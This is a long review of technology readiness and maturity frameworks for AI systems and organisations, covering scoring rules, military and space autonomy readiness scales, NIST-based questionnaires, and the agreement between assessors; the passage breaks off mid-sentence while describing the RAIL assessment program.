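| Expert systems | Fixed knowledge of a narrow field | 9 | Broad knowledge and common sense | 1 |
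| Learning by demonstration | Many examples, one domain | 9 | Few examples, any domain | 2 |
| Image and sound generation | Variations on the training material | 9 | Creative work in any domain | 2 to 6 |
| Recommender systems | Suggestions based on users' explicit feedback | 9 | Suggestions for new items that someone should create | 2 to 4 |

These ratings are now out of date. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2026) defines general-purpose AI as a system designed for a wide range of tasks across multiple domains, and notes that the EU AI Act uses the term for models that can serve as a foundation for many applications. By 2026 such models were in wide use, and a single model could perform tasks at the broad end of several of these charts.

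In 2022, generating pictures from written descriptions was still the work of research projects such as DALL-E, but it is now an everyday product. People teach a model a new clerical task on any subject by typing in a few examples, and they use the same model to translate slang, contracts and fiction. None of these uses is still at technology readiness level (TRL) 1, where researchers have only observed basic principles. Critics can still dispute whether a machine's translation of a novel is "high quality", or whether a model that answers everyday questions has common sense.

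Martínez-Plumed and colleagues did not expect the broadest kind of learning by demonstration to approach TRL 9 in the near future, partly because researchers had already worked on it for decades. A steep drop on a chart was also a poor guide to how long this broad version would take.

The charts have lasted better than the ratings. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues said progress would move the line towards the top right corner, and for language and images it did. But a general-purpose model in wide use isn't ready for every task it can attempt. A chat assistant's TRL 9 is based on a record of ordinary conversations, so a hospital that wants the same model to write discharge letters needs evidence about that task. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues make a similar point about driverless trains, which may be ready for an underground line but not for the general railway.

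In 2022, the difficulty was that general-purpose versions of a technology hardly worked. They now work well enough to sell but have more uses than anyone can test, so a readiness level for a general-purpose model still needs a stated scope. A buyer should check that the evidence covers that scope.

### Six dimensions and the lowest level

Even for a single, narrow use, one number can hide where the problems are. *Assessing Technology Readiness for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning based Innovations* (Eljasik-Swoboda, Rathgeber and Hasenauer, 2019) adapts an existing assessment program, the READINESSnavigator, to AI projects. The original program rated how ready a company was to manufacture its product, which matters little for a product made of data and code. The paper replaces that rating with six others.

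| Dimension | Number of levels | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 6 | A vague idea of using AI | A complete specification |
| Algorithm | 8 | No known approach to the problem | An algorithm in production |
| Data existence | 9 | No data and no known way to collect it | Data in hand and a working collection process |
| Data format and quality | 5 | Format not yet understood | Data of high quality |
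| Data legality | 8 | Legality completely unclear | A Supreme Court ruling that allows the use |
| Expert knowledge | 7 | Field of knowledge not yet identified | Good expert knowledge in machine-readable form |

The levels in between correspond to specific tasks. At level 5 of specification, the team defines what counts as success. On the algorithm scale, it chooses a measure of effectiveness at level 4, tests the algorithm on real data at level 5, and tunes the settings at level 6. Some dimensions depend on others. For example, a team can't pass level 4 of the algorithm scale without good real-world data.

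Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues rate a project at its lowest level in any dimension, the same minimum rule that MLTRL applies to components. Users may skip a dimension that doesn't apply. Because skipping one can raise the overall level but never lower it, a team that wants a good rating has a reason to declare its worst dimension irrelevant.

The unequal lengths of the scales cause more trouble. Data quality has only five levels, so a project that was perfect in every dimension would get an overall level of 5. Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues chose not to invent extra levels just to reach nine. Instead, they converted the levels to a common scale by hand, because their program could not yet do so. They give no formula for the conversion, although the choice of formula matters.

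Suppose a project is at level 2 of 5 for data quality and level 3 of 8 for legality. We could divide each level by the number of levels and multiply by nine. Quality then scores 3.6 and legality about 3.4, so legality is the weakest point. Or we could line up both ends of the scales, so that the lowest level always becomes 1 and the highest always becomes 9:

converted level = 1 + 8 × (level − 1) / (number of levels − 1)

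Quality now scores 3.0 and legality about 3.3, so quality is the weakest point. Managers of the same project would consult a lawyer if they used the first formula and clean their data if they used the second.

Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues say that a company need not fight a case through every court before it launches a product. A lawful product may therefore never reach the highest level of the legality scale, and under the minimum rule its overall level can't reach the top either.

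They tried the program on 25 ideas for AI products. None had been fully built and marketed by the time they wrote, and there was no comparison group, so they could not show that the ratings led to better products. The most useful evidence comes from the idea closest to the market. Its AI readiness was one level behind the rest of its technology because the team had never defined exactly what the system should learn, which the team fixed before it started building. The company was also mainly technical, and its projects tended to score higher on technology than on law or marketing, where it would have needed outside help. In both cases the managers learned what to do next from the separate ratings, and they could not have learned it from an overall level.

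### Five gates for military AI

Defence researchers have added dimensions that concern the people around a system as well as its parts. *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) proposed an AI Readiness Level with five dimensions: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) reports that Browne and colleagues interviewed defence experts, who considered the ordinary TRL scale ineffective for measuring AI. The interviews support the complaint about TRLs, but they don't show that these five dimensions are the right replacement.

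Browne and colleagues also scored some example systems, which their abstract describes as hypothetical. Vasquez and colleagues report that commercially mature examples, at TRL 9, scored as low as 1 on the new scale. The scores illustrate how far the two scales can differ when a system works in service but nobody has dealt with its AI-specific risks. Because the systems are hypothetical, the scores are not evidence of how often this happens to real military systems.

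Browne and Bailey (2025) explain the five dimensions in more detail in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*. They define alignment as how closely a system's objectives, behaviour and outputs fit the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that human commanders have set. For example, a loitering munition, which circles an area before it attacks, must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires and must not look for targets outside its authorisation. To test alignment, a team runs the system through many scenarios and fails it if it produces any forbidden action or recommendation.

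Alignment here means fit with command intent, and assessors judge it for one system in its intended role. A pass means the munition broke none of its commanders' constraints in the tests. The assessment doesn't grade the training method that produced this behaviour, and a pass can't show that the same method would work on another system. Browne and Bailey accept that complete assurance is probably impossible and that someone has to decide how much alignment is enough.

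Justified confidence means that test results give good reason to trust the system. A 5% error rate may be acceptable in a program that makes recommendations but not in one that controls a weapon. Governance covers audits, version control, monitoring after deployment and a way to shut the system down. For data readiness, assessors check whether the training and test data represent the mission. A drone trained only on summer images would score low for winter operations. Human readiness covers the training of operators and commanders, who may otherwise follow the system blindly or ignore it.

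A system must meet a minimum standard in all five dimensions before it counts as fully ready. Browne and Bailey would prefer an independent team to do the assessing, because developers tend to be optimistic. In an urgent case, they would let commanders deploy a system that only partly meets one standard, as long as the commanders know about the shortfall and take steps to reduce the risk. But a low score on alignment or confidence should stop deployment until someone corrects the problem. The paper gives few numerical thresholds, so two assessment teams could accept all five dimensions and still disagree about whether a system passes.

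The dimensions also overlap. Suppose a target-recognition model works by day but fails at dusk because its training images were mostly taken in daytime. The fault lowers the model's data readiness, and poor results in dusk tests lower justified confidence as well. The overlap does no harm if every dimension is a gate, since a system that fails two gates is no less ready than one that fails one. In a total or an average, the same fault would count twice.

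Browne and Bailey limit their framework to narrow systems that do specific tasks under human supervision. The armed forces have since become interested in more general systems. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment and national security, discusses the use of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) for intelligence analysis, cyber operations and military planning. If one model is used for all three, there is no single mission for its data to represent. Assessors would have to assess the five dimensions separately for each use, and the model might need several grades even within one dimension.

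### Trust as a separate scale

A distant spacecraft may have to act before anyone on Earth can respond, so its operators must decide in advance how much authority to give it. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) proposes two nine-level scales for such systems, one for the autonomy technology and one for trust. The researchers came from NASA, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and other space organisations.

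The autonomy scale resembles TRLs. At each level, Hobbs and colleagues describe how far the team has tested the system, how realistic its surroundings are, how finished the code is and how well the system works with its operators. The trust scale tracks who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable. This is the designer at levels 1 and 2, a tester at levels 3 and 4, and an operator at levels 5 to 8. The operator judges the system in simulation at level 5, in a relevant environment at level 6, in the operational environment at level 7, and across many conditions, including some known to cause errors, at level 8. Level 9 requires acceptance by the whole community of operators.

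Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the scales with an imaginary neural network that docks one spacecraft with another. At autonomy level 2, it docks a simulated spacecraft modeled as a single point. By level 7, it controls a real satellite in orbit, but the other spacecraft is simulated on the ground, so the two can't collide. At level 8, it approaches a real target and asks the operators for permission before each phase. The network reaches trust level 1 when the approach seems reasonable to its designer, level 5 when an operator accepts its performance on a ground-based stand-in, and level 9 when operators ask to use it.

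Trust here is a human attitude, and it may not match the system's trustworthiness, which is its real competence. Operators may trust a system too much and rely on it in situations it can't handle, or trust it too little and switch it off when it works. In one study that Hobbs and colleagues cite, a pilot thought that pilots would probably turn off an automatic system after a single mistake.

Unlike gains in the other dimensions, more trust is therefore an improvement only while the technology warrants it. Two systems might both be at autonomy level 5, with neither having passed its qualification tests. Operators have accepted system A only in simulation, so its trust level is 5. An agency has already put system B into service, where operators like it, so its trust level is 7. The minimum rule puts both systems at level 5, even though B is more dangerous because people depend on it before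 anyone has shown that they should. An average would be worse, since it would rank B above A. The gap between B's autonomy and trust levels is visible only on a chart that shows both scales.

Hobbs and colleagues present the levels as a starting point for discussion and ask for reports from anyone who uses them. In the published version, the description of code at autonomy level 7 repeats the wording for level 3, which mentions early prototypes, even though code at level 6 must already meet every flight standard. This looks like a copying error, and a team applying the scale would soon notice it.

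### The cost of more dimensions

A profile of several ratings contains far more information than one level. The six scales of Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues allow 6 × 8 × 9 × 5 × 8 × 7 = 120,960 different profiles, which the minimum rule reduces to at most nine results. But profiles are hard to rank, because one system is clearly readier than another only if it is at least as good in every dimension and better in at least one. If scores in different dimensions were unrelated and never tied, one of two systems would be clearly readier half the time with two dimensions, but only one time in 16 with five. Real scores probably rise and fall together to some extent, which makes a clear ordering more common. Even so, an official comparing two bids on five ratings will often have to decide which dimensions matter more.

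Taking the minimum across dimensions still requires a judgement about importance, because the scales are separate and someone must decide which levels match. The minimum rule has the same weakness in the ML Test Score. As the conversion example showed, renumbering a scale without changing what its levels mean can change which dimension is lowest. The result is therefore only as sound as the matching of the levels.

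A gate sets a minimum level on each scale, so the scales don't have to be matched to each other. If the rule is that the data must reach "quality measured and high" and the legal status must be "reviewed, no personal data involved", renumbering either scale changes nothing. The drawback is that gates give only a yes or a no, and someone must still decide what level each gate requires. Others can at least inspect that decision, whereas a conversion formula can hide it. A team can use gates to decide whether to deploy and the full profile to decide what to work on next.

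Recent frameworks still face a trade-off between grading several dimensions separately and combining them into one number. MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026) lists five kinds of readiness for new defence technology: the technology itself, manufacturing, buyers' commitment, a funded requirement and troops' willingness to use it. It lists a sixth scale, for software, as coming soon. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026) applies nine levels to prompts, the written instructions for a language model, and combines several dimensions into a score, with minimum thresholds to guard against weakness in any one dimension. Vasquez and colleagues merge three earlier frameworks, including the generality charts and the six dimensions, and return to a single number by taking the minimum.

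Some of the added dimensions also change what is rated, because governance and human readiness depend on the organisation that uses a system as much as on the system itself. The same target-recognition model could pass both gates in a squadron that has trained its operators and monitors the results, but fail them in a squadron that has not yet done either.

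## What do AI maturity models for organisations grade?

Most AI maturity models grade an organisation's capacity to adopt or govern AI, not how any particular system behaves. GSA's *Organizational maturity areas*, part of a US government guide for federal agencies, defines these areas as the "capacity to embed AI capabilities across the organization". Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* describes its scale for company security programmes as "not a measurement of any single AI project". Naik and colleagues searched the literature on AI agents and found that organisational models placed companies on a scale using self-assessment, surveys, interviews or simulation.

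Some models are mainly about getting value from AI, while others are about preventing harm. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which developed the original Capability Maturity Model, released an AI Adoption Maturity Model in June 2026. *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework* gives the model's aim as "predictable, meaningful value".

Together, three well-documented models cover AI adoption and responsible use. *The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide* (Bloedorn, Kotras et al., 2023) grades progress in adopting AI, including responsible use. *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger et al., 2023) describes how Microsoft researchers think responsible development should mature. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2024) turns a US government framework for managing AI risk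 into a questionnaire.

| Model | Dimensions | Levels | How assessors reach a score | Origin of the dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloedorn and colleagues | 20, in six groups | Five, from Initial to Optimized | One multiple-choice question per dimension | Commercial AI maturity models, the successor to the Capability Maturity Model, and US AI standards |
| Vorvoreanu and colleagues | 24, in three groups | Five, from Latent to Leading | Leaders and teams compare their work with written descriptions | Interviews and focus groups with 90 people |
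| Dotan and colleagues | 60 statements, in nine topics | Scores from 1 to 5 | An evaluator rates three qualities of each activity and cites evidence | The US government framework |

### MITRE's model and the value of using more AI

The AI maturity model from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, grades organisations on six groups of dimensions, which cover responsible use, strategy, organisation, technology, data, and performance. An assessment team collects documents and debates each of the 20 questions, and its leader chooses the final answer. One knowledgeable person can do this for a small project. If several business units share responsibility for a dimension, the organisation gets the lowest unit's level for that dimension. Bloedorn and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment every six to twelve months.

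For testing, an organisation is at Level 1 if it tests AI in the same way as ordinary software. At Level 2, it uses some techniques specific to AI, such as checks for bias, and at Level 3 such tests are standard. At Level 4, it builds them into how it buys and runs AI, and audits the results. At Level 5, it uses trends in those results to improve its systems. No level sets a minimum accuracy or a maximum rate of harmful errors. The Level 4 description mentions quality targets, but the organisation chooses them.

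Organisations get higher levels on several dimensions for using AI, so a regulator would be wrong to read a high level as a sign of caution. An organisation with no documented uses for AI is at Level 1 for "usage and adoption", even if it considered the technology and rejected it for good reasons. On the culture dimension, an organisation is graded higher if its workforce is "risk-tolerant" and embraces AI. Bloedorn and colleagues say that the highest level won't suit every organisation and that each should set its own targets.

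Some of the descriptions also repeat one another. The descriptions of the five levels for governing AI data are identical to those for governing AI in general. For the dimension called "robust and reliable", the top two levels repeat those for monitoring deployed systems. An organisation that monitors its systems well could therefore also get the top level for reliability, although monitoring can show that a system is unreliable without making it more reliable.

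The model emphasises adoption because Bloedorn and colleagues developed it by reviewing maturity models that companies already used. Its dimensions therefore reflect what industry considered important. Agreement among the reviewed models is not evidence that organisations at higher levels build better systems.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, cites MITRE's model as a reason for developing the AI Maturity Assessment, which adapts an existing OWASP model for secure software. According to Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment*, the domains include governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. Each has three levels, from ad hoc awareness to integrated processes that the organisation keeps improving. Organisations can use a short questionnaire or a detailed audit of evidence, so a reader needs to know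 which method produced a given level.

### One dimension of Microsoft's model, level by level

In 47 interviews, Vorvoreanu and colleagues asked specialists and developers to describe more and less mature practice. They drafted dimensions from the answers, then worked with 56 experts inside Microsoft to fill gaps and write the maturity levels. The 24 dimensions cover the organisation's foundations, how its teams approach the work, and the work itself.

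One of the 24 is identifying risks. The right-hand column below applies its levels to an imaginary team building a tool to rank job applicants.

| Level | What teams do | The team with the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Latent | They don't know what counts as a risk, and outsiders or new employees raise the problems | A newspaper reports that the tool marks down applicants with career breaks |
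| 2. Emerging | They come across risks by chance, without investigating | An engineer notices the same pattern while fixing something else |
| 3. Developing | They investigate now and then, without involving the people affected | The team looks through some rankings and guesses who might lose out |
| 4. Realizing | They investigate systematically, with input from the people affected, but struggle to set priorities | The team completes an impact assessment and talks to applicants, then can't decide which problem to fix first |
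| 5. Leading | They follow a documented plan throughout development, engage deeply with the people affected, and use data to weigh risks against benefits | The team repeats the assessment every year, before each new release stage, and when an employer wants to use the tool for promotions |

According to the Level 3 description, a team that sees many risks but can't rank them may give up on responsible AI altogether, because no system can be perfect. So a team that has just learned to look for risks could temporarily do less about them than before.

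A team at a higher level is more likely to find the problem with career breaks. But even at Level 5, the dimension covers only finding risks and deciding which ones matter. Separate dimensions cover measuring, reducing and monitoring them. Vorvoreanu and colleagues stress that the dimensions depend on one another. They also advise against calculating an overall score, noting that Level 5 for software tools does not have the same effect as Level 5 for leadership and culture.

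MITRE does allow an organisation to average some dimensions across its teams. Averaging treats the levels as evenly spaced, but MITRE says they are not, since moving up from the lowest levels often takes the most work. An average can also hide a low level in the team that matters most. If four teams are at Level 4 and one is at Level 1, the average is 3.4, but under MITRE's rule the whole organisation would be at Level 1. The lower figure is more useful if the weakest team builds the applicant-ranking tool and the others build spelling checkers.

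The top level is partly modelled on Microsoft, whose Responsible AI Standard is the source of the rule about repeating impact assessments. Level 5 for AI security requires that other companies have adopted the organisation's guidance and tools, so an organisation with excellent security that keeps its methods private would fall short. Dotan and colleagues object more generally to technology companies defining good AI governance, because those companies also lobby governments over their own regulation.

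Vorvoreanu and colleagues had not yet piloted the model with Microsoft's teams when they published it. They recommend it for planning and warn against using it to punish anyone. Their interviews are good evidence that the dimensions match specialists' experience, but the specialists weren't asked for evidence that teams at higher levels had caused less harm.

### Scoring a company against NIST's framework

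The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It has four parts: Map (learn what the risks are), Measure, Manage, and Govern (organise this work across the company). It lists recommended activities but gives no way to grade how well a company carries them out, so Dotan and colleagues set out to provide one.

The 60 statements describe actions that someone could check, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues", rather than broad claims such as "our AI systems are fair". An evaluator can score every statement or only the nine topics, and can skip statements about deployment if the company has not deployed anything yet.

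For each statement or topic, the evaluator judges three qualities as low, medium or high:

- Coverage is the share of NIST's recommended activities that the company carries out.
- Robustness means that the work is regular, systematic, properly staffed and funded, able to adapt, and connected to the rest of the business.
- Input diversity is the range of people inside and outside the company whose views inform the work.

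Low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three. A total of 3 points gives a score of 1; 4 or 5 points give 2; 6 or 7 give 3; 8 gives 4; and 9 gives 5.

Unlike the minimum rule, this method lets a strength offset a weakness. Suppose a company checks for every risk on NIST's list, with trained staff and a good budget, but never consults anyone its product affects. It gets 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points, which is a score of 3. A company that is mediocre in all three respects gets 6 points and also scores 3. The first company needs to consult the people its product affects, while the second needs to improve everything, so the written reasons behind a score are more useful than the number. Dotan and colleagues agree, and ask evaluators to record their evidence and to distinguish having no evidence that a company does something from having evidence that it doesn't.

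The paper tries the method on one topic, measuring risk, using one public document each from OpenAI and Duolingo. OpenAI's document, a 1,200-word statement from April 2023, mentioned performance and privacy but not fairness or copyright. It got a low rating for coverage, and a low rating for robustness because it hardly described any process. Duolingo's 18-page standard for its English test got a high rating for coverage and offered much stronger evidence of robustness.

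The comparison is better evidence about the two documents than about the two companies. In December 2023 OpenAI published a detailed 27-page framework for catastrophic risks. Dotan and colleagues think it suggests a high degree of robustness, but only for that kind of risk. A company that does careful work but publishes little would score badly if evaluators used only public documents.

Evaluators can average the scores within each of NIST's four parts, and comparing the averages can be informative even if they are rough. High scores for Govern and low scores elsewhere may mean that a company writes policies but doesn't follow them. But a large company with the same scores may be in the early stages of real progress, having started with policy. Small companies often do the work before they write policies. One start-up told Dotan and colleagues it feared that, without written policies, it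 would lose credit for work it already did.

For this reason they reject models that assume a single path to maturity. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) supports this view with findings that organisations often show several dimensions at once, in different subsystems or stages of development, instead of following one path.

Dotan and colleagues derived the questionnaire from NIST's text and tried it with start-up leaders, investors and ethics experts, including members of the team that wrote the framework. They chose these people for convenience and used their comments to make the questionnaire clearer and easier to use. They expect evaluators' scores to differ widely, and leave studies of how people use the model to later work.

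### Grading what is known about one system

The Trust Calibration Maturity Model grades a single AI system for a single task, rather than an organisation. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) developed it mainly at Sandia and Los Alamos, two US national laboratories, and describe it in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*. It is meant to help users trust a system as much as it deserves and no more.

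An expert who knows the system scores it from 1 to 4 on five dimensions. For performance, Level 1 means nobody knows how well the system works. Level 2 requires a known result on a similar task. Level 3 requires systematic testing on the actual task and an estimate of at least one kind of uncertainty. Level 4 requires full testing with known sources of uncertainty, plus a measurement of how well people do their work with the system's help. A system must meet every requirement of a level to receive that score.

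Steinmetz and colleagues scored two systems. One was ChatGPT with GPT-4, a 2023 model, used to answer nuclear science questions for an analyst who checks compliance with non-proliferation agreements. The other was a set of PhaseNet models, which identify when earthquake waves arrive in recordings from Italy.

| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| How well performance is known | 2 | 3 |
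| How well bias and robustness are known | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT did well on a general science benchmark, but Steinmetz and colleagues found almost no public test questions on nuclear science beyond one set of 100, so ChatGPT's performance on the actual task was largely unknown. PhaseNet scored higher because its developers had measured it on the right data. Its recall was 0.80 ± 0.05, meaning it found about 80% of the wave arrivals it should have found. If its recall had been 0.50, measured equally well, PhaseNet would still have been at Level 3.

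A higher level for performance means that users know more about the system, but a higher level for safety and security can mean that the system itself is better protected. To reach Level 3 for safety and security, a system must block attempts to misuse it, and someone must have tested this by attacking it.

Organisational models miss most of this detail. A company could be at Level 4 for identifying risks because it investigates them systematically, while one of its products is at Level 1 for robustness because nobody has tested it on unusual inputs. However, the more detailed approach requires a new assessment for every new task. Steinmetz and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping the criteria broad enough for many kinds of system makes them somewhat subjective.

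### How much validation exists

Developers of maturity models rarely test whether the levels predict anything. *A measurement framework to assess software maturity models* cites a review of 409 articles on maturity models published between 1973 and 2017, of which only 12 (3%) dealt with validation. For AI, *Artificial intelligence maturity model* (Sadiq et al., 2021) reviews 15 studies selected from 686 search results. It reports that most of the work went into developing models, "with or without" empirical validation. Its search ended in September 2020, before the models described above were published.

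Newer work has not clearly improved on this. Ogot (2025), in *A Maslow-Inspired Hierarchy of Engagement with AI Model*, reviews later models and proposes an eight-level scale. To validate it, he matched public information about General Motors, the Estonian government, the University of Texas System and the African Union's AI strategy to the levels, refining the scale as he went. This shows that the scale can describe varied organisations, but because he did not test the finished scale on new cases, it doesn't show that the levels are in the right order.

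*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) presents a model for managing staff who use their own AI tools at work. The paper calls the model "parameterized rather than empirical" because the authors chose its main numbers themselves. One researcher coded the 24 studies behind its risk frequencies, so nobody could check whether a second person would have coded them the same way.

A maturity model may be well tested, but against an outcome other than safety. Gang, Choi and Kim (2026) collected data on how companies reach AI maturity and found that strategy tends to come first. The outcome in their paper's title, *AI maturity and firm performance*, is business performance, which can improve without the company's AI becoming any safer.

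To learn whether mature organisations cause less harm, researchers would need to score companies first and count harmful incidents afterwards. But a company with a good incident log will record problems that a careless one never notices, so greater maturity might at first appear to cause more incidents. To correct for this, researchers would need outside reports, such as complaints or court cases.

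### Can a mature process produce an unsafe system?

A company can follow every recommendation in these models and still release something harmful. In the NIST-based questionnaire, for example, one statement is that the company plans how it will respond to each risk, but accepting the risk is a permitted response. Others are that a system's fairness or security "meets our standards", which the company sets itself.

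Suppose a bank finds that its loan model wrongly rejects twice as many applicants from one district as from the rest of the city. It records the finding, consults residents, and decides that the error is within its own limits. The bank could score 5 for both measuring risk and planning its response while still wrongly refusing loans to residents of that district.

Dotan and colleagues accept that their model risks ethics washing, in which a company uses a show of good process to hide poor results. They still chose to grade process, partly because fairness means different things in different settings and they wanted to let companies define it for themselves. They also argue that companies can game direct measures of harm as well as measures of process, and that a voluntary framework puts less pressure on companies to do so. That last argument would be weaker if large customers began to demand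 a minimum score.

The main argument for grading an organisation's processes is that an outsider can inspect them before anyone is hurt. A buyer can ask to see an incident log, for example. Promises are a poor substitute. Dotan and colleagues cite their earlier finding that 76% of large companies reported commitments to AI ethics, specialist staff or public advocacy in 2022, but only 9% reported practices such as documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping an incident log.

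A buyer can conclude more from a missing process than from a good one. If the bank had never compared its error rates across districts, it would have no grounds for calling the model fair. Even after the comparison, a buyer still needs to know what the bank found and what it did next. A low maturity score is therefore a good reason to ask for more evidence, though a high score does little to remove the need for it.

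Outsiders can also test the system itself before its release, if the company gives them access. Such tests are better evidence about the current version than the company's processes are, but the processes are better evidence about what will happen when the company replaces that version or when a fault appears that nobody tested for. Both kinds of evidence depend on access, and a regulator who can demand the company's internal records will learn far more than a customer who can read only its published principles.

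## Do different assessors assign the same level?

A level is useful to a buyer or regulator only if another assessor would have assigned the same level to the same system. Researchers call this reliability. It is separate from validity, which means that the level indicates what it is supposed to indicate, for example that the system will fail less often. A rule that put every product at level 4 would be perfectly reliable because assessors could never disagree, but a buyer would learn nothing about a product from its level.

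Engineers already disagreed about which level to assign with ordinary TRLs, as the disputes between Bombardier's reviewers show. Few of the people who propose scales for AI have measured how often assessors disagree. Naik and colleagues found that none of the maturity, readiness and governance models for AI agents they examined reported figures for agreement between assessors on its own levels.

### Agreement between human assessors

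The most direct measurement of agreement comes from *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026), in which two experts independently reviewed 75 "skills" for medical research, such as searching the literature or planning a study. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads to do a particular job. The experts tried out each skill, scored it out of 100 and placed it in one of four tiers: production ready, limited release, beta only or reject.

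The two experts chose different tiers for 48 of the 75 skills. Their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.30, which means only about 30% of the variation in scores came from differences between the skills, and the rest came from the raters. The gaps between their scores had a standard deviation of 12.4 points. The two middle tiers are only 10 and 15 points wide, so an ordinary difference of opinion was enough to move a skill into another tier.

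Agreement varied greatly with the type of skill. The experts differed on one of the 15 skills for designing studies, but on all 15 skills for academic writing. They also disagreed at first about all 12 skills that ended up in the reject tier. Some of this variation may come from the study's design, because a colleague replaced the first expert for the last 30 skills.

Hou and colleagues also built a program that audits skills automatically. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.449 with the average of the two experts' scores, higher than the 0.30 between the two experts. This comparison favours the program, because an average of two experts' scores is more reliable than one expert's score. If the experts' errors are independent, a third expert no better than the first two would have a correlation of about 0.37 with their average. The 95% confidence interval for the program's correlation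 is 0.25 to 0.61, which includes 0.37, so the program may agree with the experts no better than a third expert would.

Raw agreement can look high simply because most systems belong at the same level. Caliskan, Sari and Binokay (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in eating disorder research*, sorted 66 studies into three levels of readiness: 51 had tested a model only in the laboratory, 13 had reached a pilot and two described a system in clinical use. Two reviewers who assigned those levels at random, in the same proportions, would still agree on 64% of the studies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

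kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On this three-level scale, a kappa of 0.80 would require the reviewers to agree on about 93% of the studies. Two authors reached 0.80, but that figure covers all their classifications together, including the type of AI and the source of the data, so it doesn't measure how well they agreed about readiness. Three broad levels are also easier to agree on than nine narrow ones, and Caliskan and colleagues say that their scale is not a validated readiness instrument.

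Larger reviews usually settle disagreements without measuring them. For their 239 studies of brain stimulation, Souei and colleagues had two reviewers rate each study independently and choose the lower level when they were unsure. *Artificial intelligence for Traditional Chinese Medicine classic formula development* settled each TRL by discussion until nobody had an unresolved objection, and states that it reports no agreement statistic. Both procedures produce one agreed level per item, but a reader can't tell whether another team would have reached the same one. Small differences between the clinical surveys may also reflect who assigned the levels, since Berkhout and colleagues and the two earlier teams used different assessors. The large pattern, in which most clinical models stay at Level 5 or below, would hold even if assessors disagreed considerably.

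### Early attempts to automate TRLs

If a program could assign levels, it would apply the same rules every time and cost far less than a panel of experts. Vasquez and colleagues describe several attempts to build one. Dastoor and colleagues predicted TRLs for 31 technologies from publications, patents, grants and records of NASA spin-offs. Jain and Kumar sorted 136 technology trends into three bands, "watch", "prepare" and "act", and reported 84.9% accuracy. These methods estimate the maturity of a whole field, so a company would learn little from them about whether its own prototype is ready, because the prototype may be far behind the field.

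According to Vasquez and colleagues, Betancourt and colleagues (2025) trained two language models, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on about 2,500 examples to build an assistant that asks about a project and estimates its TRL. On eight real prototypes, the assistant matched the experts' rating on four and was one level off on three others.

With only eight prototypes, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of exact matches runs from about 16% to 84%. Getting within one level is also easy if most of the prototypes have similar levels, because a program that always answered "5" would be within one level of any prototype at level 4, 5 or 6. Both language models are several generations old, so newer ones might do better.

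### How the Unified AI Readiness Level works

In August 2026, Vasquez and colleagues wrote the Unified AI Readiness Level, a scale with unusually explicit rules. Its levels correspond closely to the stages of MLTRL. They also wrote a program called RAIL that applies the scale to a written description of a project.

The assessment starts with a list of test environments ranked by how demanding they are. The project's provisional level depends on the most demanding one in which someone has shown that it works.

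| Level | What the project has demonstrated |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stated principles, with no experiment |
| 2 | Exploratory experiments on sample or synthetic data |
| 3 | Results on benchmarks or in simulation, with defined measures |
| 4 | Integrated parts that work together in a controlled environment |
| 5 | Results on real data that represent the intended use |
| 6 | A working part of a larger workflow, shown to people outside the research team |
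| 7 | A prototype in the operational environment, such as a pilot |
| 8 | A complete system that meets its requirements and has any certification the law demands |
| 9 | Sustained operation with monitoring and maintenance |

Vasquez and colleagues based the levels on environments because written descriptions usually mention them, and because good benchmark results don't show that a system will work in practice. Plans don't count towards a level, and a project doesn't inherit the maturity of a ready-made model it uses. When the evidence could support either of two neighbouring levels, the lower one applies.

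If the description reveals a problem in one of the six dimensions of Eljasik-Swoboda and co-authors, such as data quality or legality, that dimension then caps the level at 6, or at 4 if the problem is more serious. A project that hasn't settled its right to use its data can't get above level 4, however good its experiments are. The caps avoid converting six scales of different lengths into one, but someone still had to decide that a serious legal problem should cap the level at 4 rather than 3.

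A dimension that the description doesn't mention has no effect on the level. This is reasonable for a program that reads only a summary, because most summaries omit things that the team has dealt with. But it also means that authors can get a higher level by leaving out a problem, such as poor data.

The program assigns a level based on how broadly the authors claim their system works. Suppose a team has tested a crop-disease detector in one greenhouse. If the team claims that it works on any farm, the level will depend on how well the tests support that claim, and one greenhouse is weak evidence. If the team claims only that it works in that greenhouse, the same tests may earn a higher level. Authors can therefore improve their rating by claiming less, which is a better incentive than the one the rule about silence creates.

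### RAIL and the ten theses

RAIL divides the work among several language-model prompts. One prompt places the project on the ladder and gives a provisional level. Six others each examine a single dimension and return a cap of 9 (no problem), 6 or 4, with a quotation from the text to justify any cap below 9. None of them sees the others' answers. Ordinary program code then calculates

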